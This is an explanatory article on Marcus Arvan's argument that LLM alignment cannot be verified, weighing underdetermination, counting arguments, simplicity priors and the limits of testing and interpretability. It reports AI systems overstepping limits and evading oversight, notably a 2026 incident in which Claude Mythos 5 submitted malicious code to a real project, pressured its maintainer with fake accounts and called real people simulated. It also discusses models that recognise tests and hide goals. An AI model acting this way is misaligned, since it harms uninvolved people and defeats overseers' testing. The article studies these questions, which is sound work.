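# Marcus Arvan's Scientific American op-ed on why AI alignment cannot be verified

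## What the op-ed said and the argument behind it

*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* is an opinion article by the philosopher Marcus Arvan, published in Scientific American on 27 January 2025. It discusses large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Arvan argues that neither testing an LLM nor examining its internal workings can show that it has learned the goals its makers intended, because infinitely many harmful rules would fit the same evidence.

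Arvan was then an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Tampa. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, now lists him as professor and chair of philosophy and religion, with fields including ethics, political philosophy, cognitive science and the philosophy of AI. The op-ed popularizes an argument he had already made at length in *"Interpretability" and "alignment" are fool's errands*, a peer-reviewed paper in the journal AI & Society. Live Science reprinted the op-ed under a new headline that calls control of a misaligned system "a fallacy". The headline fits the piece poorly, since Arvan himself recommends controlling such systems through policing and deterrence.

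An LLM learns to predict and produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The model's learned function is the rule from inputs to outputs that it actually follows after training, and the worry is that this may differ from the rule its developers intended. A model is aligned when its goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value, and misaligned otherwise.

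Developers look for misalignment partly by red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave, and partly by mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts and computations. In *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) contrast mechanistic interpretability with older methods that only correlate features of the input with the output. They favour techniques such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces some of the network's internal values and checks whether the output changes, which gives evidence about causes. They think such methods can expose deceptive reasoning inside a model, and they want developers to build alignment around them. Arvan's op-ed argues against hopes like these.

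Arvan opens with examples of AI systems misbehaving. Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot threatened to kill a philosophy professor and steal nuclear codes. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot told a user it could send an army of drones after them, a system from Sakana AI rewrote its own code to get around a time limit, and Google's Gemini told a user to die. With AI spending on course to pass a quarter of a trillion dollars in 2025, Arvan asks why developers had not fixed these problems. He answers that they are attempting something impossible, and he calls his argument for this a proof.

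### The argument

The op-ed gives the argument quickly and the paper gives it in order. Put together from the op-ed and the paper's abstract, it runs like this:

1. A model can meet far more situations than anyone can test. Some of the most important ones are out of reach altogether: no LLM has ever had power over humanity, so no test has shown how one behaves when it does. Researchers can have a model simulate control of critical infrastructure, and then they have to extrapolate.
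2. Researchers cannot simply read off the learned function. LLMs are so complex that people must infer it, largely from the outputs they observe and from the activity they observe in the network. Arvan defends this in sections 2 and 3 of the paper.
3. For every aligned function that fits those observations, endlessly many misaligned functions fit them equally well. This is the work of sections 4 to 7.
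4. So no body of evidence, however large, settles which function a model has learned. Section 8 extends the conclusion to the model's components.

Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the same evidence fits more than one hypothesis. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points. These curves agree at every measured point but differ between and beyond them.

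Arvan calls his misaligned functions time-limited. Each one matches the intended rule up to some time or condition and departs from it afterwards. The op-ed compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell humans the truth "until I gain power over humanity", at exactly midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of the model's own goals. Every true answer a model gave in 2025 is consistent with both rules.

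In general, let *f* be the intended rule, *T* any moment after the last observation, and *g* any other rule. Define *h* as the rule that requires what *f* requires before *T* and what *g* requires from *T* onward. Every observation that fits *f* also fits *h*, since all the observations come from before *T*. Changing either *T* or *g* gives a different *h*. Collecting more data moves the last observation forward and eliminates some of these rules, but those with a later *T* still fit the data as well as *f* does.

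On Arvan's reasoning, looking inside the network doesn't help, because the same argument applies there. Suppose researchers find a component that is active whenever the model answers truthfully, and the model starts lying when they switch it off. This is evidence that the component produces honesty, but Arvan would answer that it is equally evidence that the component produces honesty until *T*. This claim needs more defence than the one about outputs, because two copies of the same network that have learned different rules must differ somewhere in their parameters, so there is at least something to find. The paper also draws on the theory-ladenness of observation and Saul Kripke's paradox about rule-following, two problems about how anyone can work out what their observations mean.

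### The numbers

"The basic issue is one of scale," Arvan writes, and he offers several figures to show it. Most of them need correcting.

Arvan starts with chess, which he says has 10^40 possible legal moves and between 10^111 and 10^123 possible moves in total. But a player usually has only a few dozen legal moves to choose from. Numbers around 10^40 are estimates of how many positions can arise on the board, and numbers around 10^120 are estimates of how many different games are possible. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the number of games in 1950. He assumed about thirty choices for each player, which gives roughly 10^3 possibilities for each pair of moves, and a typical game of forty pairs, which gives about 10^120 games. Arvan's comparison with the number of atoms in the universe (usually put at around 10^80) therefore works for games but not for positions.

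Arvan then says that ChatGPT "appears to consist of" about 100 billion simulated neurons and 1.75 trillion parameters. The parameter count is an unconfirmed estimate. OpenAI reported 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 in 2020 but declined to give a figure for GPT-4. The neuron count looks far too high. GPT-3 had a little under five million neurons, counting the units in its feed-forward layers, as interpretability researchers usually do. A hundred billion neurons sharing 1.75 trillion parameters would have fewer than twenty each, whereas a GPT-3 neuron had about 25,000. The exact figures matter little to Arvan's argument, which depends only on the network being too big for anyone to read.

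Arvan's more important claim is that users could give ChatGPT an "uncountably large number" of prompts. In mathematics, a set is uncountable if even an endless list could not include all its members, as with the real numbers. The number of possible prompts is finite, because an LLM reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and can take in only so many at a time. Without a length limit, the number would be infinite but still countable, since one could list the prompts of one token, then those of two, and so on. Arvan also counts physical situations, which may well vary continuously. But a situation can affect a model only through the input it produces, so two situations that produce the same tokens count as one input.

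The number of possible prompts is finite but enormous. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt is exactly 1,000 tokens long, which is a page or two of English, there are 10^5 choices at each of 1,000 places, or 10^5,000 possible prompts. A billion computers, each trying a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, would have tried about 4 × 10^35 by now. The point about coverage therefore still holds after the correction, because no test programme will ever try more than a vanishing fraction of what a user could type.

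Arvan's last figure is the number of functions an LLM can learn, which he calls "for all intents and purposes, infinite". The number is finite, though large enough to justify his qualifier. If each of the 1.75 trillion parameters he cites takes up 16 bits, the network has at most 2^(28 trillion) possible settings, and it cannot compute more functions than it has settings. At least 2^(10^5,000) rules could be defined over 10^5,000 prompts, so the network could represent only a tiny fraction of them. This calculation doesn't identify which rules it could represent, and they may well include one as short as "tell the truth until you have power".

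### Goodman's emeralds

The pair of truth-telling rules in the op-ed copies a famous puzzle that Nelson Goodman set out in the 1950s in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* and called the new riddle of induction. The op-ed does not mention the puzzle, but the paper's abstract names it as one of Arvan's sources.

Suppose that every emerald examined before some time *t* was green, and people conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defines a new word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is therefore grue as well as green, so each observation that supports "all emeralds are green" equally supports "all emeralds are grue". But the first hypothesis predicts that the next emerald dug up after *t* will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

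Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" doesn't. He introduced a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen could define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker the definition of "green" is the one that mentions a time. Which word looks artificial depends on the language one starts from.

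Arvan's example has the same structure, with a model's answers in place of emeralds, truthfulness in place of greenness, and "tell the truth until *T*, then lie" in place of "grue". One small difference is that Arvan imagines a single model that turns from honest to dishonest, whereas no emerald changes colour in Goodman's original version. The grue emeralds that nobody has examined by *t* were blue all along. Goodman noted that people occasionally read "grue" in something like Arvan's way, as applying to stages of a thing rather than the whole, and he thought basically the same riddle arose.

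Goodman thought people are right to expect green emeralds, and he wanted to know what makes them right, given that the observations alone fit both hypotheses. His answer was that "green" has a long record of use in successful predictions, which he called entrenchment, and "grue" has none. Few philosophers have been fully satisfied with that answer. But the riddle only calls for some ground beyond the data for preferring one hypothesis to another. Claiming that there is no such ground, or that the grue-like hypotheses win, is a further step. Arvan needs a step of this kind to get from "the evidence fits both rules" to "nobody can know which rule the model has learned".

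No LLM gained power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, the date in the op-ed. The second rule required a model to start lying if it gained power at that moment, so a model that had learned this rule would have gone on telling the truth, just like a model that had learned the first one. The passing of the date therefore doesn't show which of the two rules a model learned. A simpler rule, to tell the truth until 2026 and lie from then on, could be tested, and a model that still answers honestly has not learned it. But Arvan can replace 2026 with 2027 or 2050, or drop the date and keep the condition about power.

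Dropping the date may be better. A trained LLM has no clock, so it gets the date from its input, for instance from an operator's prompt or a web page that mentions last week's news. In a real model, a time-limited function would therefore be a rule triggered by something in the input, and a sign that the model controls a power grid could trigger it just as well as a date.

### What Arvan concludes

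Arvan concludes that no research can find out whether an LLM will misbehave "until it is already too late to prevent". Writing better goals into the model does not help, he argues, because any goal can be interpreted in ways its developers never wanted. He gives two examples from films. In *The Matrix Reloaded*, the machines keep people enslaved while giving each of them a kind of choice, and in *I, Robot*, the AI tries to enslave humanity to protect people from one another. On this view, a developer who asks for "what's best for humanity" cannot tell which interpretation the model has learned.

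He also thinks safety research does harm, because at best it can create the illusion that developers have solved the problem. His example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and said it had "mapped the mind" of an LLM after isolating millions of concepts in the network. Arvan says it had not. He argues that however well a model does in tests, there are still infinitely many misaligned concepts it "may learn later", perhaps just when it gains the power to escape human control.

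The argument so far is purely logical and would apply equally to a model with no motive to deceive anyone. Arvan then adds that LLMs recognise when people are testing them, hide their capacities, and go on deceiving after safety training. He thinks this happens because they learn to reason strategically, and the best strategy for a system with misaligned goals is to conceal them. If LLMs were misaligned, he concludes, people would probably learn of it too late, once the models had concealed it for "just long enough to cause harm". Unlike Goodman's emerald example, this second argument involves a motive. It also rests on evidence about how actual models behave, so it could be wrong even if the claim about endless rules is right, and vice versa.

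Arvan proposes managing AI the way societies manage people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour, deter bad behaviour and correct those who misbehave. He says the problem lies as much with people as with the AI, because researchers, legislators and the public want to believe that safe and interpretable models are within reach.

The paper goes further than the op-ed on one point. The op-ed's sentence about models that hide their goals describes only what would happen if LLMs were misaligned. In the paper's abstract, Arvan concludes that misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment at every point in time and on any amount of evidence.

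## Whether endless misaligned possibilities make misalignment likely

If Arvan's paper is right that misalignment is always vastly more likely than alignment, a developer who has tested a model for ten years and seen nothing wrong should still think the model is very likely misaligned.

The claim builds on Arvan's count of time-limited rules, but counting possibilities does not show how likely they are. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance only if the draw is fair. If the organiser rigged the draw so that one ticket won half the time, there would still be 999,999 others, but counting them would not help predict the result.

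So Arvan needs a further premise about priors, which are how probable one takes each hypothesis to be before considering the evidence in question. The misaligned rules are together more probable than the aligned one if each rule has a roughly similar prior, but they may not be if their priors are much smaller. Assigning similar priors follows what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable unless there is a reason to favour some of them.

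### What equal weights would imply

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Someone observes that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But 19^16 rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. Anyone who weights all the rules equally therefore still gives every answer a one-in-nineteen chance, and has learned nothing about any other unobserved number either.

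Giving every rule equal weight would therefore make it impossible to predict anything about a model, including whether its next reply will be in English or in random characters. It would not favour misalignment in particular. It would also give no grounds for expecting the models Arvan worries about, which stay fluent and cunning after they turn on people.

The rules on an endless list can't all have equal weight, because probabilities have to add up to 1 and infinitely many equal positive numbers add up to infinity. Any workable prior therefore has to give less and less weight to exceptions with very late dates, which makes it harder to defend the claim that misalignment stays more probable "at every point in time".

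A pessimist might put only 1% of the initial weight on "tell the truth" and 99% on rules that switch to lying at some date. Half of that 99% goes to a switch in the first month, a quarter to the second month, and so on. Each month of honest answers eliminates the rules for that month. After a year, the remaining switching rules have a combined weight of 0.99/4,096, or about 0.024%, while "tell the truth" still has its original 1%, making it about 41 times as likely as a later switch. Other priors would make this faster or slower, but if "tell the truth" starts with any weight, the combined weight of the remaining switching rules eventually falls below it.

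No amount of testing can rule out an exception that depends on a condition no test can create, such as an AI having power over humanity. How likely such an exception is therefore depends on how likely it was before testing.

The probability of misalignment also depends on what counts as one possibility. Someone could divide LLMs into those that stay honest and those that turn dishonest at some point, and give each group half the probability. Someone else could count each possible date of turning dishonest as a separate possibility and become nearly certain of dishonesty. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post about the goals of superintelligent AI, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks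 the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole circle. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the line is produced, which for an AI means specifying how training works.

A commenter replied that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The post's author answered that hardly any of the possible DNA that could produce something as clever as a mouse would produce something with legs, yet evolution makes legs all the time. The author still thinks a counting argument can be some evidence, but that it is weaker the less it reflects how developers train AI systems.

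### Bridges, medicines and people

Arvan's count also applies outside AI. Every observation of a sound bridge fits the rule "carries traffic", but also fits "carries traffic until noon on 1 March 2031, then collapses". Similar rules fit the record of a medicine that has been safe for fifty years or a colleague who has been honest for twenty. If the number of such rules made misalignment nearly certain for LLMs, it would also make disaster nearly certain in these cases, so in philosophers' terms the argument proves too much.

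In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges uses a similar example against Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. A civil engineer can tell whether a bridge will hold without listing every possible arrangement of steel and concrete. Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that proteins could not have evolved because so few possible proteins work. Gyges argues that both treat a highly structured search as a random draw.

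A defender of Arvan could say that engineers have a good theory of steel and everyone has a lifetime's experience of other people, but nobody has a comparable understanding of LLMs. An LLM may also be able to tell when it is being tested, which steel cannot do. These are good reasons to trust an LLM less than a bridge. But they come from knowledge about bridges and LLMs, not from the number of ways each could go wrong, which is endless for both.

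### Belrose and Pope's parody

The best-known attack on counting arguments in AI safety, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), appeared about a year before Arvan's op-ed. It was a response to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other goals. One argument in the report was that a great many goals would lead a model to scheme, but only fairly specific goals would let it do well in training without scheming, so other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

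Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the argument. A network can fit its training examples and then do anything on new ones, which is called overfitting. There are far more ways to overfit than to learn the general pattern, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a useless network.

Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible rules for assigning a sum to each pair has about 430 million digits. The network was trained on only 992 problems. Ruling out every rule that gets any of those problems wrong shortens the number by only about 4,000 digits, and almost all the remaining rules are very bad at addition. Yet networks trained this way do learn to solve problems that weren't in their training data.

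Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad rules. Goldstein's group deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%, although their parameters were close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%. Ordinary training did not produce the bad networks, even though they were all around the one it did produce.

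Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of future AI systems spontaneously starting to scheme is perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much too confident given what they show. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare, and they spend only a few paragraphs on positive evidence about what training favours.

Carlsmith answered that he prefers a looser version of the argument, concluding only that scheming deserves substantial probability while people know little about what training favours. He imagines a man who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. Without other information, Chinese is a sensible guess. But Carlsmith agrees that information about the man's tastes could quickly outweigh these numbers.

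Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He gave an exercise about points that lie along a straight line. A great many programs compute the line, because the shortest one can be padded with comments and other junk without changing what it does. Counting programs therefore favours the line over memorising the points and doing something arbitrary elsewhere, even though there seems to be only one way to learn the line and endless ways to memorise the points.

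Another participant said Belrose and Pope were attacking a strawman, since earlier arguments for scheming were based partly on complexity and so didn't assume equal weights. That may be true of those arguments, but it doesn't help Arvan, because he counts functions in his abstract, and Hubinger agreed that a counting argument about functions doesn't work.

### What training favours

Choosing a network's parameters at random is very different from choosing a rule at random, because many parameter settings produce the same rule, and far more settings produce some rules than others. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that simple rules tend to have more settings that produce them.

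Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this in networks that learn Boolean functions, which turn a string of zeros and ones into a yes or a no. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with their complexity, but they found that the networks' bias towards simple functions exactly counteracts this growth. That is close to a direct answer to the counting argument, because it means that the greater number of complex functions does not make them more likely overall.

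In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) examined how much of a network's success is due to gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce errors. Using small image classifiers, they compared it with an estimate of what would happen if someone kept drawing random parameters until the network got every training image right. Gradient descent generally did better on new images, but its advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), keeping a network's parameters small, which is standard practice, also strongly favours rules that can be written as short programs.

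None of this measures whether LLM training favors honesty or deceit. Mingard's and Pakman's groups experimented on simple tasks, and Pakman's networks had at most about 152,000 parameters. The meaning of "simple" is also unclear. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that the bias Mingard and colleagues describe stands in for one universal preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the length of a description depends on the language, so any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language.

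This is Goodman's point about "grue" again, except that people can choose the language they use to describe emeralds but not which rules a given network learns easily. The network's design, data and training method determine that, so it is a matter of fact that researchers can investigate with experiments.

### A worked example

An invented calculation shows how much depends on the prior. Bayes' rule for comparing two hypotheses is:

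posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. "Tell the truth" and "tell the truth until *T*, then lie" predict the same answer on every test before *T*, so the likelihood ratio for those tests is 1 and the posterior odds are the same as the odds before testing.

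The prior gives each rule a weight that halves for every extra bit (zero or one) in the shortest program that computes it. Hubinger's padding shows why one might weight rules this way. Among programs of exactly 1,000 bits, a rule that needs 100 bits leaves 900 to fill with junk, so about 2^900 programs compute it. A rule that needs 120 bits leaves 880, so about a millionth as many programs compute it.

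Now suppose that adding a dated exception to the plain rule costs 20 bits, plus a code for the date. The first date has a code of 1 bit, the second 2 bits, the third 3 bits, and so on for ever. Compared with the plain rule, all the exceptions together weigh:

2^-20 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2^-20 = 1/1,048,576

Although there are infinitely many of these exceptions, their combined probability is still only about one in a million. Other ways of coding the dates give at most the same total, provided that no date's code begins with another date's code.

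The 20 bits are made up. If an exception added only 3 bits, the odds would be eight to one, and a model that already keeps track of dates might need very little extra to represent one. Still, the example shows that an infinite number of misaligned rules can have a tiny total probability.

### Misaligned rules without a date

A defender of Arvan could fairly reply that the tests added nothing to the calculation. The odds against the dated exceptions were a million to one both before and after the tests, so all the confidence came from an assumption about which rules are simple. Arvan's more modest claim, that we can't tell from the test results alone which rule the model has learned, therefore still holds.

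Rules with dated exceptions are also easy to argue against. The rule "pursue my own goal, and behave well while people are watching" is harder to dismiss because it needs no date or list of special cases. A capable model could work out for itself that it should pass the tests, which is the strategy Arvan described in Scientific American. Such a rule might be about as simple as honesty. If it took 3 bits more to describe than honesty, its chance against honesty would be one in nine, and if it took 3 bits fewer, eight in nine. Testing doesn't change those chances if the model behaves well in every test.

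One commenter on Belrose and Pope's post argued that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". On this argument, a rule that sets the goal as helpfulness has to specify helpfulness, so it is longer than a rule that leaves the goal to chance, and nearly all the goals that chance could produce are bad.

On the other side, Belrose and Pope say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. Carlsmith, who takes scheming seriously, also thinks that the extra reasoning it requires counts against it more than the simpler goals count in its favour. The commenter answered that anyone worried about powerful AI already assumes that it can plan and deceive, so the need for those abilities no longer counts against scheming.

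A small experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which another commenter on the post brought up, gives some support to both sides. They trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned an obvious misaligned rule, which was to go right. When the coin was moved in just a couple of per cent of the training levels, the AI learned to get the coin, even though astronomically many bizarre rules would also have fitted the new levels. But the fix worked because going right now produced visible failures, and a model that behaves well whenever it is watched doesn't produce any.

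### Hard or impossible

No alignment researcher appears to have published a substantial reply to Arvan. The closest thing to an exchange is a forum comment that uses his paper to argue against Yudkowsky. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, but he said he wasn't claiming that anything was impossible in principle. He thought that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He worries that nobody has that knowledge now and that there may not be time to develop it.

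The commenter says this understates the problem. They argue that no such textbook could ever exist, because at any point in the future, a model might still misbehave later, which makes the problem "recursively unsolvable".

But a textbook would only have to explain which kinds of training make honest rules much more probable than deceptive ones, without ruling out every later date. A count of possible functions doesn't show that people could never learn this, though it might still be very hard. Yudkowsky warns in his own list that the simplest rule a model could learn from its training may not be the one people wanted.

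## Whether tests and inspection can reveal hidden misalignment

A model that behaves well only while people are watching will pass every test it recognises. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a theorem about how little testers can conclude from such a pass.

### What passing a test shows

In the theorem's setting, a tester sees a finite set of conversations with a model. The model's policy determines how likely each reply is, given the conversation so far and any cues that accompany testing, such as a safety notice at the top of the prompt or the familiar layout of a benchmark question. The model doesn't have to understand that it is being tested, as long as its replies depend on such cues.

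The theorem assumes that policies can depend on such cues, and that the possible policies include two that agree on everything the tester can see but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test can show which of the two the model has, a result Santos-Grueiro calls normative indistinguishability. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the second assumption. If the two policies produce the same replies with the same probabilities in every test, nothing calculated from the results can distinguish them.

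Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. During testing, blue guardrails always mark the safe route. One version of the agent avoids lava whatever it sees, while another takes the safe route only when there are many guardrails and otherwise tries a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

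Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told it was deployed. After about 1,500 training examples, it gave the right label every time on new prompts. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, it gave the right label in 459 of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label.

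This experiment shows that a network can learn to switch when somebody trains it to, but not how often ordinary training has that effect. Santos-Grueiro therefore goes too far in arguing from it that a bias towards simple rules won't reliably keep such policies out. This particular switch also depended so heavily on exact wording that a tester who rephrased the prompts would have noticed something odd.

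Arvan's unconditional claim is much stronger than the theorem. Santos-Grueiro denies having proved a "universal impossibility result". The theorem covers only evidence from behaviour and does not establish how probable the misaligned policy is.

The paper also includes a more hopeful result, which is that a model can treat tests and real use differently only to the extent that it can tell them apart. Suppose half of a model's conversations are tests, and nobody who sees what the model sees could tell which ones with more than 55% accuracy. Then any type of behaviour can be at most 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. If the gap were larger, someone could use the behaviour to guess with more than 55% accuracy.

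This gives developers a good reason to make tests realistic. It is less reassuring about disasters that need to happen only once, because a 10-point gap leaves ample room for them. Real power over people would also be a cue, and no safe test can fully reproduce it.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, unintentionally found out how some models behave towards real people. It was testing their hacking skills by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but they also had access to the real internet. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted outside the limits of the exercise. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, whose usual cyber safeguards were switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

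In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. It described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, though UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run for UK AISI with simulated tools and no internet connection. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or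 asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the researchers reworded the question.

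Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. It pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although such files are common in real projects. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign that everything was fake, although it really was 2026. Every bad reason the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the training details to check this.

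A tester who only asked Mythos 5 what it thought of attacking strangers would therefore have been badly misled. Watching it work was much more informative, because in 60% of runs across 100 other simulated scenarios the researchers built, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

Arvan could cite this incident as a case of a model giving good answers but behaving badly. However, the misconduct wasn't hidden, and testing exposed it. The model also doesn't appear to have been secretly waiting for the right moment to carry out a plan, since the suspected cause is an excessive drive to complete whatever task it is given.

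### When models recognise a test

Newer Anthropic models did far better in the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

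This problem, called evaluation awareness, makes good results harder to trust. Bad results can also mislead, because a model that takes its surroundings to be fake may do things it wouldn't do in a real situation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but it correctly identified its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

Even so, testers can't dismiss misbehaviour just because the model said it was in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 said much the same about a real person. OpenAI has also found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where models were doing real work, they reasoned that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence of misalignment, whether or not the model mentions being in one.

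### Plus, quus and looking inside

Santos-Grueiro proposes looking inside the model. An honest model and one that is honest only in tests might give the same answers but compute them differently, so a researcher who could see the computation might be able to tell them apart. Arvan rejects this, partly because of two older problems in philosophy.

The theory-ladenness of observation is the idea that what people think they observe depends on what they already assume. A network component that a researcher labels "honesty" might instead track confidence, or answers that the listener will like, if those happened to go along with truth in the researcher's examples. Mistakes like this are easy to make, but researchers can look for them, for instance by checking what the component does when the model makes a confident false statement.

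The other problem comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has only added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in all other cases, including 68 and 57. The person's past answers can't show which rule they meant, because 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50.

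Kripke's sceptic goes further than Goodman. The sceptic claims that even someone who knew everything about the person's mind and history would find no fact that made it true that they had meant plus. The person's having always been disposed to say 125 doesn't supply that fact, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what someone would say isn't always what they should say given what they meant.

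For AI safety, however, people need to know what a model would do. If a model reliably answers 125, people relying on the sum don't need to know whether it "meant" plus. A trained network's parameters also determine how likely each output is for any given input, so someone who has them can run the network on 68 + 57. For a simple device, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, engineers can check all 65,536 possible inputs or prove from the wiring that the circuit never switches to another rule.

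Nobody can do this for an LLM, but the obstacle there is size and complexity. Kripke's paradox would apply equally to a pocket calculator.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) gives Arvan better support. It investigates whether a network's behaviour has only one correct mechanistic explanation, using networks small enough to try every candidate. One network computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues searched it for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce the behaviour on their own, and then for ways to read each circuit as a set of logical operations. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 readings each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

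This result matters to anyone who claims to have found the only mechanism behind something an LLM does. But XOR has only four possible inputs, and the explanations all predict the same output for each. They differ only in how the network gets its answers, whereas Arvan's aligned and misaligned rules differ in what the answers will be. The ambiguity would become dangerous if two explanations of a large network predicted the same output for every input researchers had tried, but different outputs for one that mattered.

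### Anthropic's map of concepts

Arvan's example of overconfident inspection is *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in May 2024, eight months before the op-ed. Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite Sonnet's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Many of these items, called features, corresponded to recognisable concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up far enough, the model said it was the bridge.

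The researchers extracted millions of features, but Anthropic said at the time that these were only a small part of what the model had learned. Finding all the features with the same method would have taken more computing power than training the model took. So Arvan is right that nobody had mapped the whole mind of an LLM, as Anthropic had acknowledged despite the work's grand title.

Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). But a month later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research and said he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

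As of late 2026, no such scan exists for the leading models. When UK AISI investigated Mythos 5, it relied mainly on the model's written reasoning and answers to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues say this reasoning was crucial to understanding the incident, but acknowledge that it came from the model they were investigating and that they had no clear way to verify it.

### Finding a goal that someone planted

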